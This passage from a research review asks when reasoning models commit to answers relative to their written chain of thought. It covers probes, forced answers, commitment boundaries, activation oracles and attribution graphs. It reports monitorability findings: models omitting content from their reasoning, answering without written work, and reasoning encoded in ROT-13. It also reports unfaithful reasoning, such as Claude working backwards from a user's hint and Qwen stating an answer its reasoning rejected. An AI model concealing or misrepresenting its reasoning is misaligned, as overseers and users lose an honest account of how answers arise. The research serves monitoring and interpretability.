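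Reasoning models often write things like "Wait, that's wrong" or "Let me reconsider". If R1 wrote them even when its answer was never in doubt, they would be the clearest sign that its reasoning was a performance. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor label backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations in each response. They then compared the 215 R1 responses to MMLU in which the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout with the other 307.

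The monitor found 0.020 changes per step in the confident responses and 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. Boppana and colleagues conclude that these changes are genuine when they appear.

According to the paper's abstract, the changes occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. That is too strong. R1's overall rate of 0.038 per step implies that roughly 15% of the changes came in responses where the probe stayed confident throughout. The less confident group also includes responses in which the probe dipped just below 90% once, which is hardly a large shift. And if R1 produces phrases that signal a change at a background rate of 0.020 per step whatever its confidence, that rate would account for nearly half of those in the less confident responses too.

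If the phrases reflected changes of mind, they should also appear close to shifts in the probe's prediction. Boppana and colleagues looked for the phrases within ten steps of any shift of at least 20 percentage points. When R1 answered MMLU questions, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one. This did not hold for GPQA, and the results for GPT-OSS were inconsistent. The pattern also changed considerably with the size of the window and of the shift, and the team concludes that the phrases and the shifts have no simple relationship in time.

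### Stopping the reasoning early

If the model keeps writing long after its answer has settled, stopping it could save computation. Boppana and colleagues ended the reasoning as soon as the probe's confidence in one option passed a threshold, and used that option as the answer.

Boppana and colleagues give different figures for the tokens saved. In the abstract, they report saving up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy. In their detailed results for R1, they saved 68% on MMLU with a threshold of 95% and 50% on GPQA with a threshold of 80%, keeping 97% of the original accuracy in both cases. In their summary on the website of Goodfire, the company where most of them work, they report a saving of up to 68%.

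The savings on GPQA are compatible with the finding that R1 really reasons on these questions, because reasoning counts as performative only if the text lags behind the model's confidence. R1 might work out an answer in the first half of its reasoning, write it down, and spend the second half checking it. The second half would then usually be unnecessary for the answer, but the monitor would have identified the answer as early as the probe did.

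Early stopping also tests whether the remaining reasoning matters, and the small loss of accuracy shows that it occasionally does. If a model originally got 90% of questions right, keeping 97% of that accuracy would leave it with about 87%. Early stopping is therefore better suited to saving money on routine questions than to showing that any particular answer was final.

### Larger models and less written reasoning

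How early an answer is available also depends on the model's size. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU experiment on four distilled versions of R1, smaller models trained to imitate its responses. Averaged over all positions, the best probe's accuracy was 55% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion, 73% for 32 billion and 88% for the full R1. In the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the reasoning. The gap between probe and monitor was also narrower in the small models, particularly in the first half.

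The team suggest that larger models have more of the answers available from the start, while smaller ones have to work them out in writing. This agrees with Lanham and colleagues' finding that a smaller model depended more on its reasoning. But if a small model's answers vary more from one run to the next, even a perfect probe would predict them poorly at the start, whether or not the model relies on the written reasoning. The probes were also less reliable in some of these models. For the 14-billion-parameter model, most layers' probes failed, perhaps because the training was unstable.

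In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, forced answers became less accurate during the second half of the reasoning, when the model should have been approaching its final answer. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a forced answer may depend too heavily on what the model is working through when it is cut off, making the answer plausible but different from the model's actual belief. In the smallest model, forced answers were much less accurate than the probe throughout. The team suspect that this is because ending the reasoning abruptly puts the model in a situation unlike its normal writing. A forced answer that differs from the final one is therefore weak evidence that the model was still undecided.

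R1 and GPT-OSS date from 2025, and newer models can do far more without written reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, measured this by how long a person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate without a chain of thought. It found that this length has doubled roughly every year. The underlying paper, by Gould, Ward and colleagues, used more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and strategic reasoning.

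The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a larger jump in mathematics. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarizes Taylor and colleagues' tests of new models. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. At one doubling a year, that increase would have taken nearly three years, although the two studies used different problems.

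Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models reason better without a chain of thought when they predict text better after initial training, and that some changes to a model's architecture also help. One possible change is to use a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times for each token. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra has this design. The loop returns results from late layers to early ones without a written token, so the model can finish a longer calculation before it writes anything.

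These results widen the range of questions on which a model could have its answer before it starts to reason, but they do not show that it does so when it can write out its reasoning. A model that can solve a problem without written reasoning may still follow such reasoning to a different answer. Cox and colleagues' models did this when given misleading reasoning about anachronisms that they could judge without written reasoning.

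Newer models also have more control over what they write. AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, and recent models managed this more often than earlier ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. AISI's result applies to models given explicit instructions, and 凤凰网科技 notes that the study gives no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. When models do leave things out, a more sensitive monitor would have less to find in the text, and the activations might be the only place to look for the missing reasoning.

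## Finding the sentence at which an answer settles

Forcing a model to answer after every sentence of its chain of thought produces a record of how its choice develops. Lanham and colleagues used such records to measure how often the reasoning mattered. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used them to find the sentence at which the answer settles, which they call the commitment boundary. They call the reasoning after it epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

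### Cutting the reasoning after every sentence

The team samples a complete chain of thought and splits it into *n* sentences. For each *i* from 0 to *n*, they keep the first *i* sentences, end the reasoning there, and append the words "Therefore, the final answer is". The model then writes its most probable answer. The team compares this answer with the one forced after the whole chain, whether or not the full-chain answer is correct.

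They also record a confidence, pᵢ, which is the probability of the likeliest token at the point where the answer begins. It measures how sure the model is of whatever answer it would give at that cut. A threshold halfway between the confidence with no reasoning and the confidence with all of it,

τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀)

sorts the cuts into three stages:

- No-guess: the confidence is at or below τ.
- Mid-guess: the confidence is above τ, but the forced answer differs from the final one.
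- Final-guess: the confidence is above τ, and the forced answer matches the final one.

The boundary *i*\* is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 4 or 6. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Sentence | Forced answer | Confidence | Change | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no reasoning) | 50 | 0.20 | | no-guess |
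| 1. There are 25 multiples of 4. | 25 | 0.40 | +0.20 | no-guess |
| 2. There are 16 multiples of 6, which makes 41. | 41 | 0.60 | +0.20 | mid-guess |
| 3. But the multiples of 12 count twice. | 41 | 0.30 | −0.30 | no-guess |
| 4. There are 8 of those, so the total is 33. | 33 | 0.95 | +0.65 | final-guess |
| 5. Wait, 12 × 8 is 96, so 8 is right. | 33 | 0.96 | +0.01 | final-guess |

The threshold is 0.20 + ½(0.96 − 0.20) = 0.58. The largest rise comes at sentence 4, so that is the boundary, and sentence 5 is epiphenomenal.

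The formula does not require the answer at the largest rise to be the final one. If the confidence had been 0.20 after sentence 1 and 0.90 after sentence 2, the boundary would have been sentence 2, where the model's answer was still 41. This probably happened rarely, since Scalena and colleagues report that mid-guesses almost disappeared after the boundary. (Their appendix defines the confidence as the probability of the final answer's first token, which would avoid the problem but leave hardly any room for confident mid-guesses.)

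### Where the boundary falls

The team tested three open-weight reasoning models, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B, on competition mathematics (MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025), ZebraLogic logic puzzles, and GPQA-Diamond. In 3,119 GPT-OSS traces from MATH-500, the largest rise in confidence was a median of 4.6 times the second largest.

Probabilities can make a steady change look abrupt because they flatten out near 0 and 1. If every sentence multiplied the odds on an answer by nine, its probability could go from 4% to 25%, 75% and 96%, and the largest rise would be 2.3 times the second largest. For that ratio to reach 4.6, each sentence would have to multiply the odds by almost thirty. Even that steady change would be over within a few sentences, so the answer does seem to settle quickly.

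The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens in Gemma 4, depending on the questions, and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS. Scalena and colleagues conclude that its position depends more on the model family than on difficulty. But the percentage also depends on how much a model writes after the boundary. A model that solves a problem in 300 tokens and checks it for another 1,700 has its boundary at 15%. If it checked for only 300 tokens, the boundary would be at 50%, even though it reached the answer at the same point. So Gemma's percentages may be low more because it checks its answers at length than because it decides early.

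The reasoning before the boundary often contained real alternatives. GPT-OSS traces with mid-guesses on MATH-500 averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. Separate attempts at the same problem also tended to produce the same mid-guesses, which would be unlikely if the guesses were random. Sentences beginning with words like "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so they are a poor sign that the answer is still undecided.

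### Changing numbers before and after the boundary

To test whether the later reasoning matters, the team altered numbers in GPT-OSS's AIME traces by adding or subtracting up to five, then forced the model to answer. In one condition, they kept the whole trace and altered numbers only after the boundary. In the other, they cut the trace at the boundary and altered numbers in what remained.

| Share of numbers altered | Answers preserved, altered before the boundary | Answers preserved, altered after it |
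|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The two conditions differ in both where the errors are and how much text remains. When the errors come after the boundary, the model can still read the intact derivation and often the answer, but when they come before it, the model has only the damaged part and none of the later restatements or checks. AIME answers are whole numbers, so altering the total in the boundary sentence could change the forced answer simply because the model copies it. A fairer test would alter the early numbers and leave the rest of the trace in place.

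The results also count against the view that the later text has no influence on the answer, since altering half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers. In normal runs, the model still takes this text as input, but the text mostly repeats the answer and so seldom changes it.

There may also be no single boundary between useful and useless reasoning. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scored each step by its causal effect on the answer and found steps that mattered interleaved with "decorative" steps that had almost no effect. On MATH problems, more than 30% of the steps written by one large model, Kimi-K2.6, were decorative.

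### Detecting the boundary from activations

Forcing an answer after every sentence takes a lot of compute, so Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to predict the stage from the activations at the ends of recent sentences. A probe "fires" when it predicts the final-guess stage for two sentences in a row. They trained the probes on MATH-500 and also tested them on the other three sets of questions. Results for those three sets are in brackets below.

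| Model | Detected | Fired early | Never fired | Tokens saved (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 92% (69–97%) | 6% (3–20%) | 0% (0%) | 35% (6–35%) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62% (98–99%) | 16% (0%) | 25% (1–2%) | 55% (40–44%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% (78–98%) | 2% (0–21%) | 0% (0–2%) | 48% (13–55%) |

The detection rates are less precise than they look. The paper describes detection as firing within two sentences of the boundary. In its detailed results, however, detections, early firings and misses add up to about 100%, with no separate share for late firings. Detection therefore probably means firing at or after the boundary. On MATH-500, the median delay was 9% to 30% of the trace. The figures for Gemma on MATH-500 are also doubtful, because the appendix gives its best probe a detection rate of 95% with no misses.

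The abstract says that stopping at the boundary shortens reasoning by up to 55% with negligible impact on performance, while the conclusion puts the reduction at up to 35%. The loss of accuracy was not always negligible. When GPT-OSS stopped at the first predicted final-guess on MATH-500, it used 39% fewer tokens but kept only 89% of its original accuracy. Waiting for five such predictions in a row reduced token use by 26% and kept 98% of the accuracy. On ZebraLogic, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% while token use fell by just 6%.

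A probe could succeed by detecting that the model has just written its answer, as in sentence 4 of the example. Unlike Boppana and colleagues, Scalena and colleagues did not compare their probes with a text monitor, so the boundary does not show that the answer was hidden from a reader. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) separately dates when GPT-OSS 20B commits to a direction to move in and when its text shows that commitment. It dates commitment from the point after which the forced action never changes, and looks in the text for a sentence that concludes in favor of the chosen action, with no later sentence naming a different one. Such a sentence appeared in only 753 of 1,276 decisions, so in the other 41% a reader would have found no clear moment of commitment in the text.

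### Traces in which reasoning was unnecessary

Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which the reasoning clearly helped. They dropped those in which the model was right when forced to answer without reasoning, and those in which its confidence in the correct answer rose by less than 0.5. This removes the cases in which a correct answer might have settled before the reasoning began, so the study cannot be used to estimate how common pre-committed answers are. The filtering may also explain why their findings on difficulty disagree with those of Boppana and colleagues, who found the most performative reasoning on easy questions.

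Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did not apply this filter. They forced the model to answer before the reasoning and after each sentence of it. For GPT-OSS 20B at medium reasoning effort, the answer stayed the same throughout in 8% of traces on numerical mathematics problems, 50% on multiple-choice questions and 93% when the model had to pick one tool from a list. The filter therefore probably matters little for mathematics but a great deal for multiple-choice questions like those in GPQA.

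Even if the answer is the same at every cut, the model may be working it out afresh each time, since choosing the obvious tool takes little computation.

In the same data, the point at which the model counts as having decided depends heavily on how a decision is defined. On the mathematics problems, GPT-OSS's forced answer changed almost 14 times per trace, or 2.7 times excluding changes that did not last. Only about a quarter of the reasoning came after the last change. By Scalena and colleagues' definition, between 32% and 57% of the same model's reasoning came after the boundary, although the two studies used different sets of traces. The largest rise in confidence can come well before the answer stops changing. Similarly, players of the card game first rated a good deck highest long before they did so consistently.

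### What a forced answer can and cannot show

A forced answer shows that the model can produce that answer from the text so far, but not that it had stopped considering others. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that demanding an answer pushes the model to commit when it might have kept deliberating.

One way to test whether an answer has settled is to reword the request for it, since a settled answer should stay the same. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) cut mathematical reasoning off at many points and asked for the answer in two ways at each. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% of the time in the final third. Many early answers therefore seem to be placeholders that the model produces because it has to write something.

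Even when repeated forced answers agree, the model may not have settled on that answer. In one trace, ten forced answers in a row were 37, but the model went on to reach the correct answer, 46. Two annotators examined 134 cases in which repeated forced answers agreed on a wrong result. They judged that the model had settled on that result in only 25% of cases and had not yet converged on any answer in 57%. They attributed the rest to formatting errors.

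A forced answer can also be wrong when the model would reliably reach the right one by continuing to reason. In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100. A tenth of the way through the reasoning, the forced answer was 50, but when the model continued freely from the same point, it reached the correct answer of −50 in all eight attempts. This shows that the outcome was predictable, but not that the answer was already available, because continuing gave the model time to work it out. Wang and Zhu nonetheless conclude that models know the answer before they can say it.

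Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, separate these two quantities. At any cut *t*, let π be the probability that the forced answer is correct, and Φ the probability that the model will be correct if it keeps reasoning. Two traces may both have a Φ of 50% while their forced answers are correct 75% and 25% of the time. Further reasoning would harm the first and help the second, but Φ alone cannot tell them apart. An exact forecast already allows for everything the model might write next, so its expected value after the next step is the same as its value now:

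E[Φ(*t* + 1) | text up to *t*] = Φ(*t*)

The probability π has no such constraint. It can rise steadily as the model works out an answer that was predictable all along.

To compare the two, Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which a small reasoning model (1.5 billion parameters) gave a correct forced answer, and let the model continue four times from each. At 348 of them, all four continuations kept the answer. This supports the idea of a boundary, at least for correct answers to mathematics problems, because the experiment tests several possible continuations, whereas Scalena and colleagues followed only the one the model had already written.

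At 90 of these points, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence in which the model appeared to notice an error and named a wrong answer. When forced to answer immediately, the model gave the planted answer 64% of the time. When allowed to continue reasoning, it ended with the planted answer only 5% of the time and was correct 94% of the time, almost as often as without the planted sentence. A forced answer can therefore follow the most recent sentence even when the model would have rejected that answer with further reasoning.

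Forced answers may also identify the wrong sentence as the one that settles the answer. In the invented example, they place the boundary at the sentence that computes 33. But the model will almost certainly reach 33 once it has noticed that the multiples of 12 count twice, even though the sentence noting this lowers the confidence of the forced answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) describe this limitation in *Thought Anchors* and offer an alternative. They remove a sentence, let the model write 100 new continuations from that point, and compare the final answers with those from continuations that keep the sentence. They count only the new continuations in which the replacement sentence differs in meaning from the original.

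By this measure, the most influential sentences were plans and expressions of doubt, including decisions to backtrack. With forced answers, calculations appeared most important. The study used only 20 traces, from ten hard problems that the model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, so the pattern may differ on easier questions. A commitment boundary may often mark the calculation that produces an answer, even though an earlier sentence had already made that answer likely.

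### Tasks that allow no early answer

On problems with no shortcut, the answer should appear only when the work is done. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes to predict the final answer from single activations throughout the reasoning on 12 tasks. In one task, Parity, the model must determine whether a digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. Because one more occurrence reverses the answer, a partial count is almost useless for predicting it.

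In Qwen3-32B, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.52 two digits before the end of the count and 0.51 one digit before it. The probability jumped to 0.94 right after the model counted the last digit, then peaked at 0.97. A smaller model that Xu and colleagues trained on these tasks showed the same late jump. In another task, which asks whether two points belong to the same loop, the answer became readable only after the model had traced a complete path or loop.

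The models also did little better than chance on Parity when they answered without reasoning. A failed probe alone does not prove that the information was missing, but the two results together make a hidden early answer unlikely. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models could sometimes answer arithmetic problems correctly at the prompt, but forced answers became stably correct only near the end of the reasoning.

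On questions that mainly require knowledge, the probe detected the answer early, but its early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that early activations contain a rough impression of the answer but no precise plan for reaching it.

Their finding that exact answers appear only a step or two before the end is compatible with a boundary halfway through the text. The Parity figures are counted back from the end of the calculation, whereas Scalena and colleagues measure from the end of the reasoning, which may include long checks.

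### Answers that change after the reasoning

An answer may not be settled even at the end of the reasoning. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models questions and then challenged their answers eight times, with remarks such as "Are you sure?" or suggestions of a wrong answer. In one case, Qwen3-32B correctly answered C to a question about where tonsil tissue is found. After the first challenge, it reasoned through the question again and concluded that the answer was C, but then told the user it was D.

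On two multiple-choice benchmarks, Qwen3-32B answered some questions correctly at first and later got them wrong. In about half of the first wrong responses to these questions, the reasoning still reached the correct answer. With the separate reasoning turned off, the share was 13% to 15%. These percentages come from few cases, since with reasoning on, the model changed a correct answer on only 67 questions in one benchmark and 40 in the other.

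Another language model, GPT-4o, agreed with the original judge about the reasoning's conclusion in 86 of 100 such cases. But both judges read the same text, shortened to 6,000 characters. If this removed the end of longer traces, both may have missed a late change in the conclusion.

Li and colleagues also looked at the probabilities of the answer letters immediately after the reasoning. Among cases with correct reasoning but a wrong answer, the correct letter had an average probability of 0.82 and was the most probable letter 84% of the time. They conclude that something overrides the correct answer as the model writes its response. Chance may explain some of these wrong answers, because a model that samples from such probabilities will pick another letter about 18% of the time, and the analysis includes only cases in which the model wrote a wrong letter.

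Scalena and colleagues could not have observed this kind of change, because their "final answer" is also a forced answer, taken after the complete reasoning. To find out whether the user receives the answer that settles at the boundary, they would have to compare that answer with the response the model writes on its own.

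## Reading a planned answer without training on answer labels

Researchers train probes on examples labeled with the model's final answers, and forcing a model to answer may produce an answer it would not otherwise have had. Other methods need neither labels nor forcing. Researchers can use the logit lens to translate an activation into words, an activation oracle to answer questions about it, or an attribution graph to trace the internal signals that led to a word.

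### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A model normally converts an activation into word probabilities only after its top layer. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same conversion to a middle layer. It rescales the activation to a standard size, giving h, and multiplies it by a stored vector u_k for each token *k* in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit:

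s_k = u_k · h

The lens then turns the scores into probabilities with the same formula as an attention probe.

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, with the vectors (2, 0) for "walk", (1, 1) for "drive" and (0, 1) for "the". A rescaled activation of (2, 1) gives them scores of 4, 3 and 1, which convert to probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 4%, so the lens shows "walk".

The conversion is meant for the top layer, and earlier layers may arrange the same information differently. If a middle layer stored the two numbers in reverse order, as (1, 2), the scores would be 2, 3 and 2, and the logit lens would wrongly show "drive". The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues developed, corrects this by learning a translation for each layer *l*:

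h′ = A(*l*) h + b(*l*)

Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b until the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible on ordinary text, so nobody has to label any answers. In the example, A would swap the two numbers back. But the tuned lens learns to use any clue to the final output, so it may show a word that the model has not yet worked out at that layer.

Both lenses show candidates for the next word, so they are poorly suited to finding an answer that comes much later. Just before a chain of thought, the next word may be "First", and a lens could show that word even if the activation also contained an answer the model had already committed to.

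The logit lens can still recover content that the text obscures. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, a cipher that turns "California" into "Pnyvsbeavn". In the middle-to-late layers, the lens often showed the English word that the model was writing in cipher. Fang and Marks recovered much of the reasoning by collecting these words and having a small language model turn them into readable sentences. They caution that light training on enciphered English may have left the middle layers mostly unchanged, so a cipher that arose in some other way could be harder to read.

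### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built each oracle from a copy of the model under study, usually by adding a small set of weights and training only those. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the team adds an activation v from the original model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

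h′ = h + |h| v / |v|

The oracle then writes its answer as usual.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the original model had received, such as what tone to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, or requests for up to 20 tokens from before or after the activations.

The team then tested the oracles on models that others had trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle's answer was correct 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. Since the word was not in the prompt, the oracle must have used some information that was not stated in the text.

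Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. Repeated sampling can expose some of the guesses. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report 46.6% accuracy on the secret words when the oracle received a single activation. When they asked ten times and kept only the cases where at least eight answers agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases remained.

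Repeated sampling doesn't detect text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the text from the activations and answers from the reconstruction. An oracle might recover the question about Ralph's iPhone this way and judge the anachronism itself. Because the oracle is a copy of the same model, it would probably reach the same answer every time, even if the original model had not yet reached one.

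To discourage this, Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on questions about later parts of a chain of thought. They chose questions that would be hard to answer from the earlier text but might be answerable from its activations. The improved oracles were less vague, but they still often invented details. Further training on specific tasks from Ivanova and colleagues' collection did not make them better than simple linear probes.

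An oracle's failure to report an answer is also inconclusive, because the activation may still contain the answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether an activation contains a concept from whether the oracle can express it in words.

### The car wash question

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) used one of Karvonen and colleagues' oracles to study a simple mistake. A user who wants to wash a car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

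Jo asked Qwen3-8B the question with five system prompts (instructions that precede the user's message), with and without separate reasoning. Of 210 responses, 194 recommended walking, 10 recommended driving and 6 recommended neither. In every setting, 85% to 100% of responses recommended walking, even when the prompt said the car was in the user's driveway.

Reasoning hardly helped, although nine of the ten correct responses used it. In an earlier run it had seemed to help more, but Jo found that 31 responses had reached the 1,024-token limit before giving an answer. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the apparent benefit disappeared.

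These results show a consistent mistake but not when the model makes it. Jo also tried to score whether each response gave its answer before its reasoning, but the measure failed validation, and Jo drew no conclusions from it.

For the activation test, Jo used 16 responses that recommended walking and six that recommended driving. The oracle received activations from six places in each response: the start, three points on the way to the recommendation, the tokens just before it, and the recommendation itself.

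The last of these served as a check, since a working oracle should report a recommendation that is already in the text. When asked "What answer is this model going to give?", the oracle correctly answered "walk" for only two of the 16 walking responses. It was correct for seven when asked "What is the model recommending?" and for 11 when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" Jo suggests that the open question was too unlike the oracle's training, and argues that a negative result means little unless the same wording has passed such a check.

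Naming the options also pushes the oracle to choose one even when it has no evidence. Jo therefore asked the same question about activations from eight unrelated prompts, on topics such as recipes and philosophy. The oracle said "walk" in only four of 23 clear answers. Its preference for "drive" may have come partly from the question, which named that option last. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) deals with this problem by asking an oracle a two-option question with the options in both orders.

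Just before the recommendation, the oracle output "walk" for 10 of the 16 walking responses and 5 of the 6 driving ones. Both rates were significantly higher than for the unrelated prompts. Jo also checked whether the oracle was merely repeating nearby words. It output "walk" in five of the eight cases where the activations came from words that included "drive" or "driving" but not "walk".

That check rules out simple copying, but the oracle may have reconstructed the question and answered it itself. The oracle is a modified copy of Qwen3-8B, which nearly always says "walk" to this question. The unrelated prompts could not reveal this because they did not contain the question.

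The driving responses make this explanation more likely. At least five of the six used separate reasoning, and Jo scored the recommendation in the visible answer, so the oracle's input came from after that reasoning. If the oracle had detected the coming answer, its output should have been "drive". Jo's explanation is that the model defaults to "walk" and that long reasoning occasionally overrides this default late. However, the oracle's answers did not distinguish the two groups. As predictors of the recommendation, they have an AUC of about 0.40, although six driving responses are too few to measure this well.

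The evidence that the model committed to an answer before any reasoning is even weaker. Only the activations from the start of the response precede the reasoning, and from these the oracle output "walk" for six of the 16 walking responses, compared with four of 23 for the unrelated prompts. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. The rise from six at the start to 10 just before the recommendation was not significant either.

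Jo calls all the activation evidence preliminary because it comes from one model, one question, one layer and a small, non-random selection of responses. A larger set of responses to the same prompt, some ending in "walk" and others in "drive", would show whether the oracle can detect anything beyond the question itself.

### How an attribution graph works

An oracle doesn't show how it reached its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, took to produce particular words.

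The individual neurons in a model's feed-forward components usually take part in many unrelated computations. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce those components' outputs from 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the equations for a simpler transcoder that covers one layer:

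z = f(W₁h + b₁)

output ≈ W₂z + b₂

Here h is the input to the feed-forward component, z lists the strength of each feature, and f is a function that helps keep most of those strengths at zero.

An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt contributed to one output token. Each arrow's weight is the amount by which one feature directly raises another. For example, if a "Texas" feature has a strength of 2 and each unit adds 0.3 to a "say Austin" feature, the arrow between them has a weight of 0.6. Removing the weak arrows leaves a few main paths. When Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one path ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

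The graph describes the transcoder's approximation of the model, with an error term for what the transcoder fails to reproduce. The graph is therefore a hypothesis about the model, and Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, Claude answered "Sacramento".

### A rhyme chosen before the line is written

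Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only at the end of the line. A graph for the word "like" showed the "rabbit" features promoting a comparison, which led up to the word "rabbit".

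When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the change affected the middle of the line as well as its last word. In another test, they suppressed both candidates and added a "green" feature from a different poem, at one token position at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. Across 25 randomly chosen poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

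Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence of how Claude normally writes than adding "green" is, because it removes a signal that Claude had produced itself. The signal was present before the text revealed the rhyme, and it influenced which word Claude chose. It is less clear whether Claude had already decided on "rabbit". Since "habit" was active too, Claude may have been considering several words at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed them or because Claude did not always plan.

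### An answer worked backwards from a hint

In another example, Claude had to multiply cos(23423) by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Claude can't calculate this cosine directly. It gave the value as 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. (The true value is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians.) In the graph, the 0.8 came from features for the suggested 4 and for division by 5. Claude had worked backwards from the user's answer and presented the result as a step towards it.

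Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 made Claude less likely to write 0.8. Lindsey and colleagues also changed the user's suggested answer, and Claude's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. When the problem used the square root of 0.64, which Claude can calculate, the graph showed Claude computing the square root of 64, and the user's suggestions did not change its final answer.

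Turpin and colleagues had inferred from models' outputs that a biased prompt could shape the reasoning. The graph shows the steps by which a suggested answer produced a particular number in the text. But the user supplied that answer, so the example doesn't show that Claude also works backwards from answers it has chosen itself. Lindsey and colleagues also couldn't explain why Claude relied on the hint, because their method doesn't trace what directs attention.

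They present such cases to show that a mechanism exists, not how common it is. Their graphs gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published only the successes. Each graph explains only one token, so tracing a decision through hundreds of tokens of reasoning would require many graphs.

### Planning in other models

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a signal as a plan only if it causes a later word and shapes the words leading up to it. In one task, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is", and has to write "an" before "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote "an" where it was needed, and became less likely to do so when they removed its features for the planned noun. In couplets, the models often identified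 a rhyme ahead of time, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report planning much more widely, in 23 open models, the smallest with one billion parameters. They steered one token at the end of a couplet's first line towards a different rhyme. Most models then used the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. To check whether the earlier words in the second line led up to the rhyme, they deleted the first line and the second line's final word and had the model complete what remained. Every model still chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance.

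In most of these models, however, steering worked well only on the last word of the first line. Shifting that word's activation from a "wing" rhyme to a "light" rhyme may change only the sound the model has to match. The model could attend to that sound while writing, without having chosen a word in advance.

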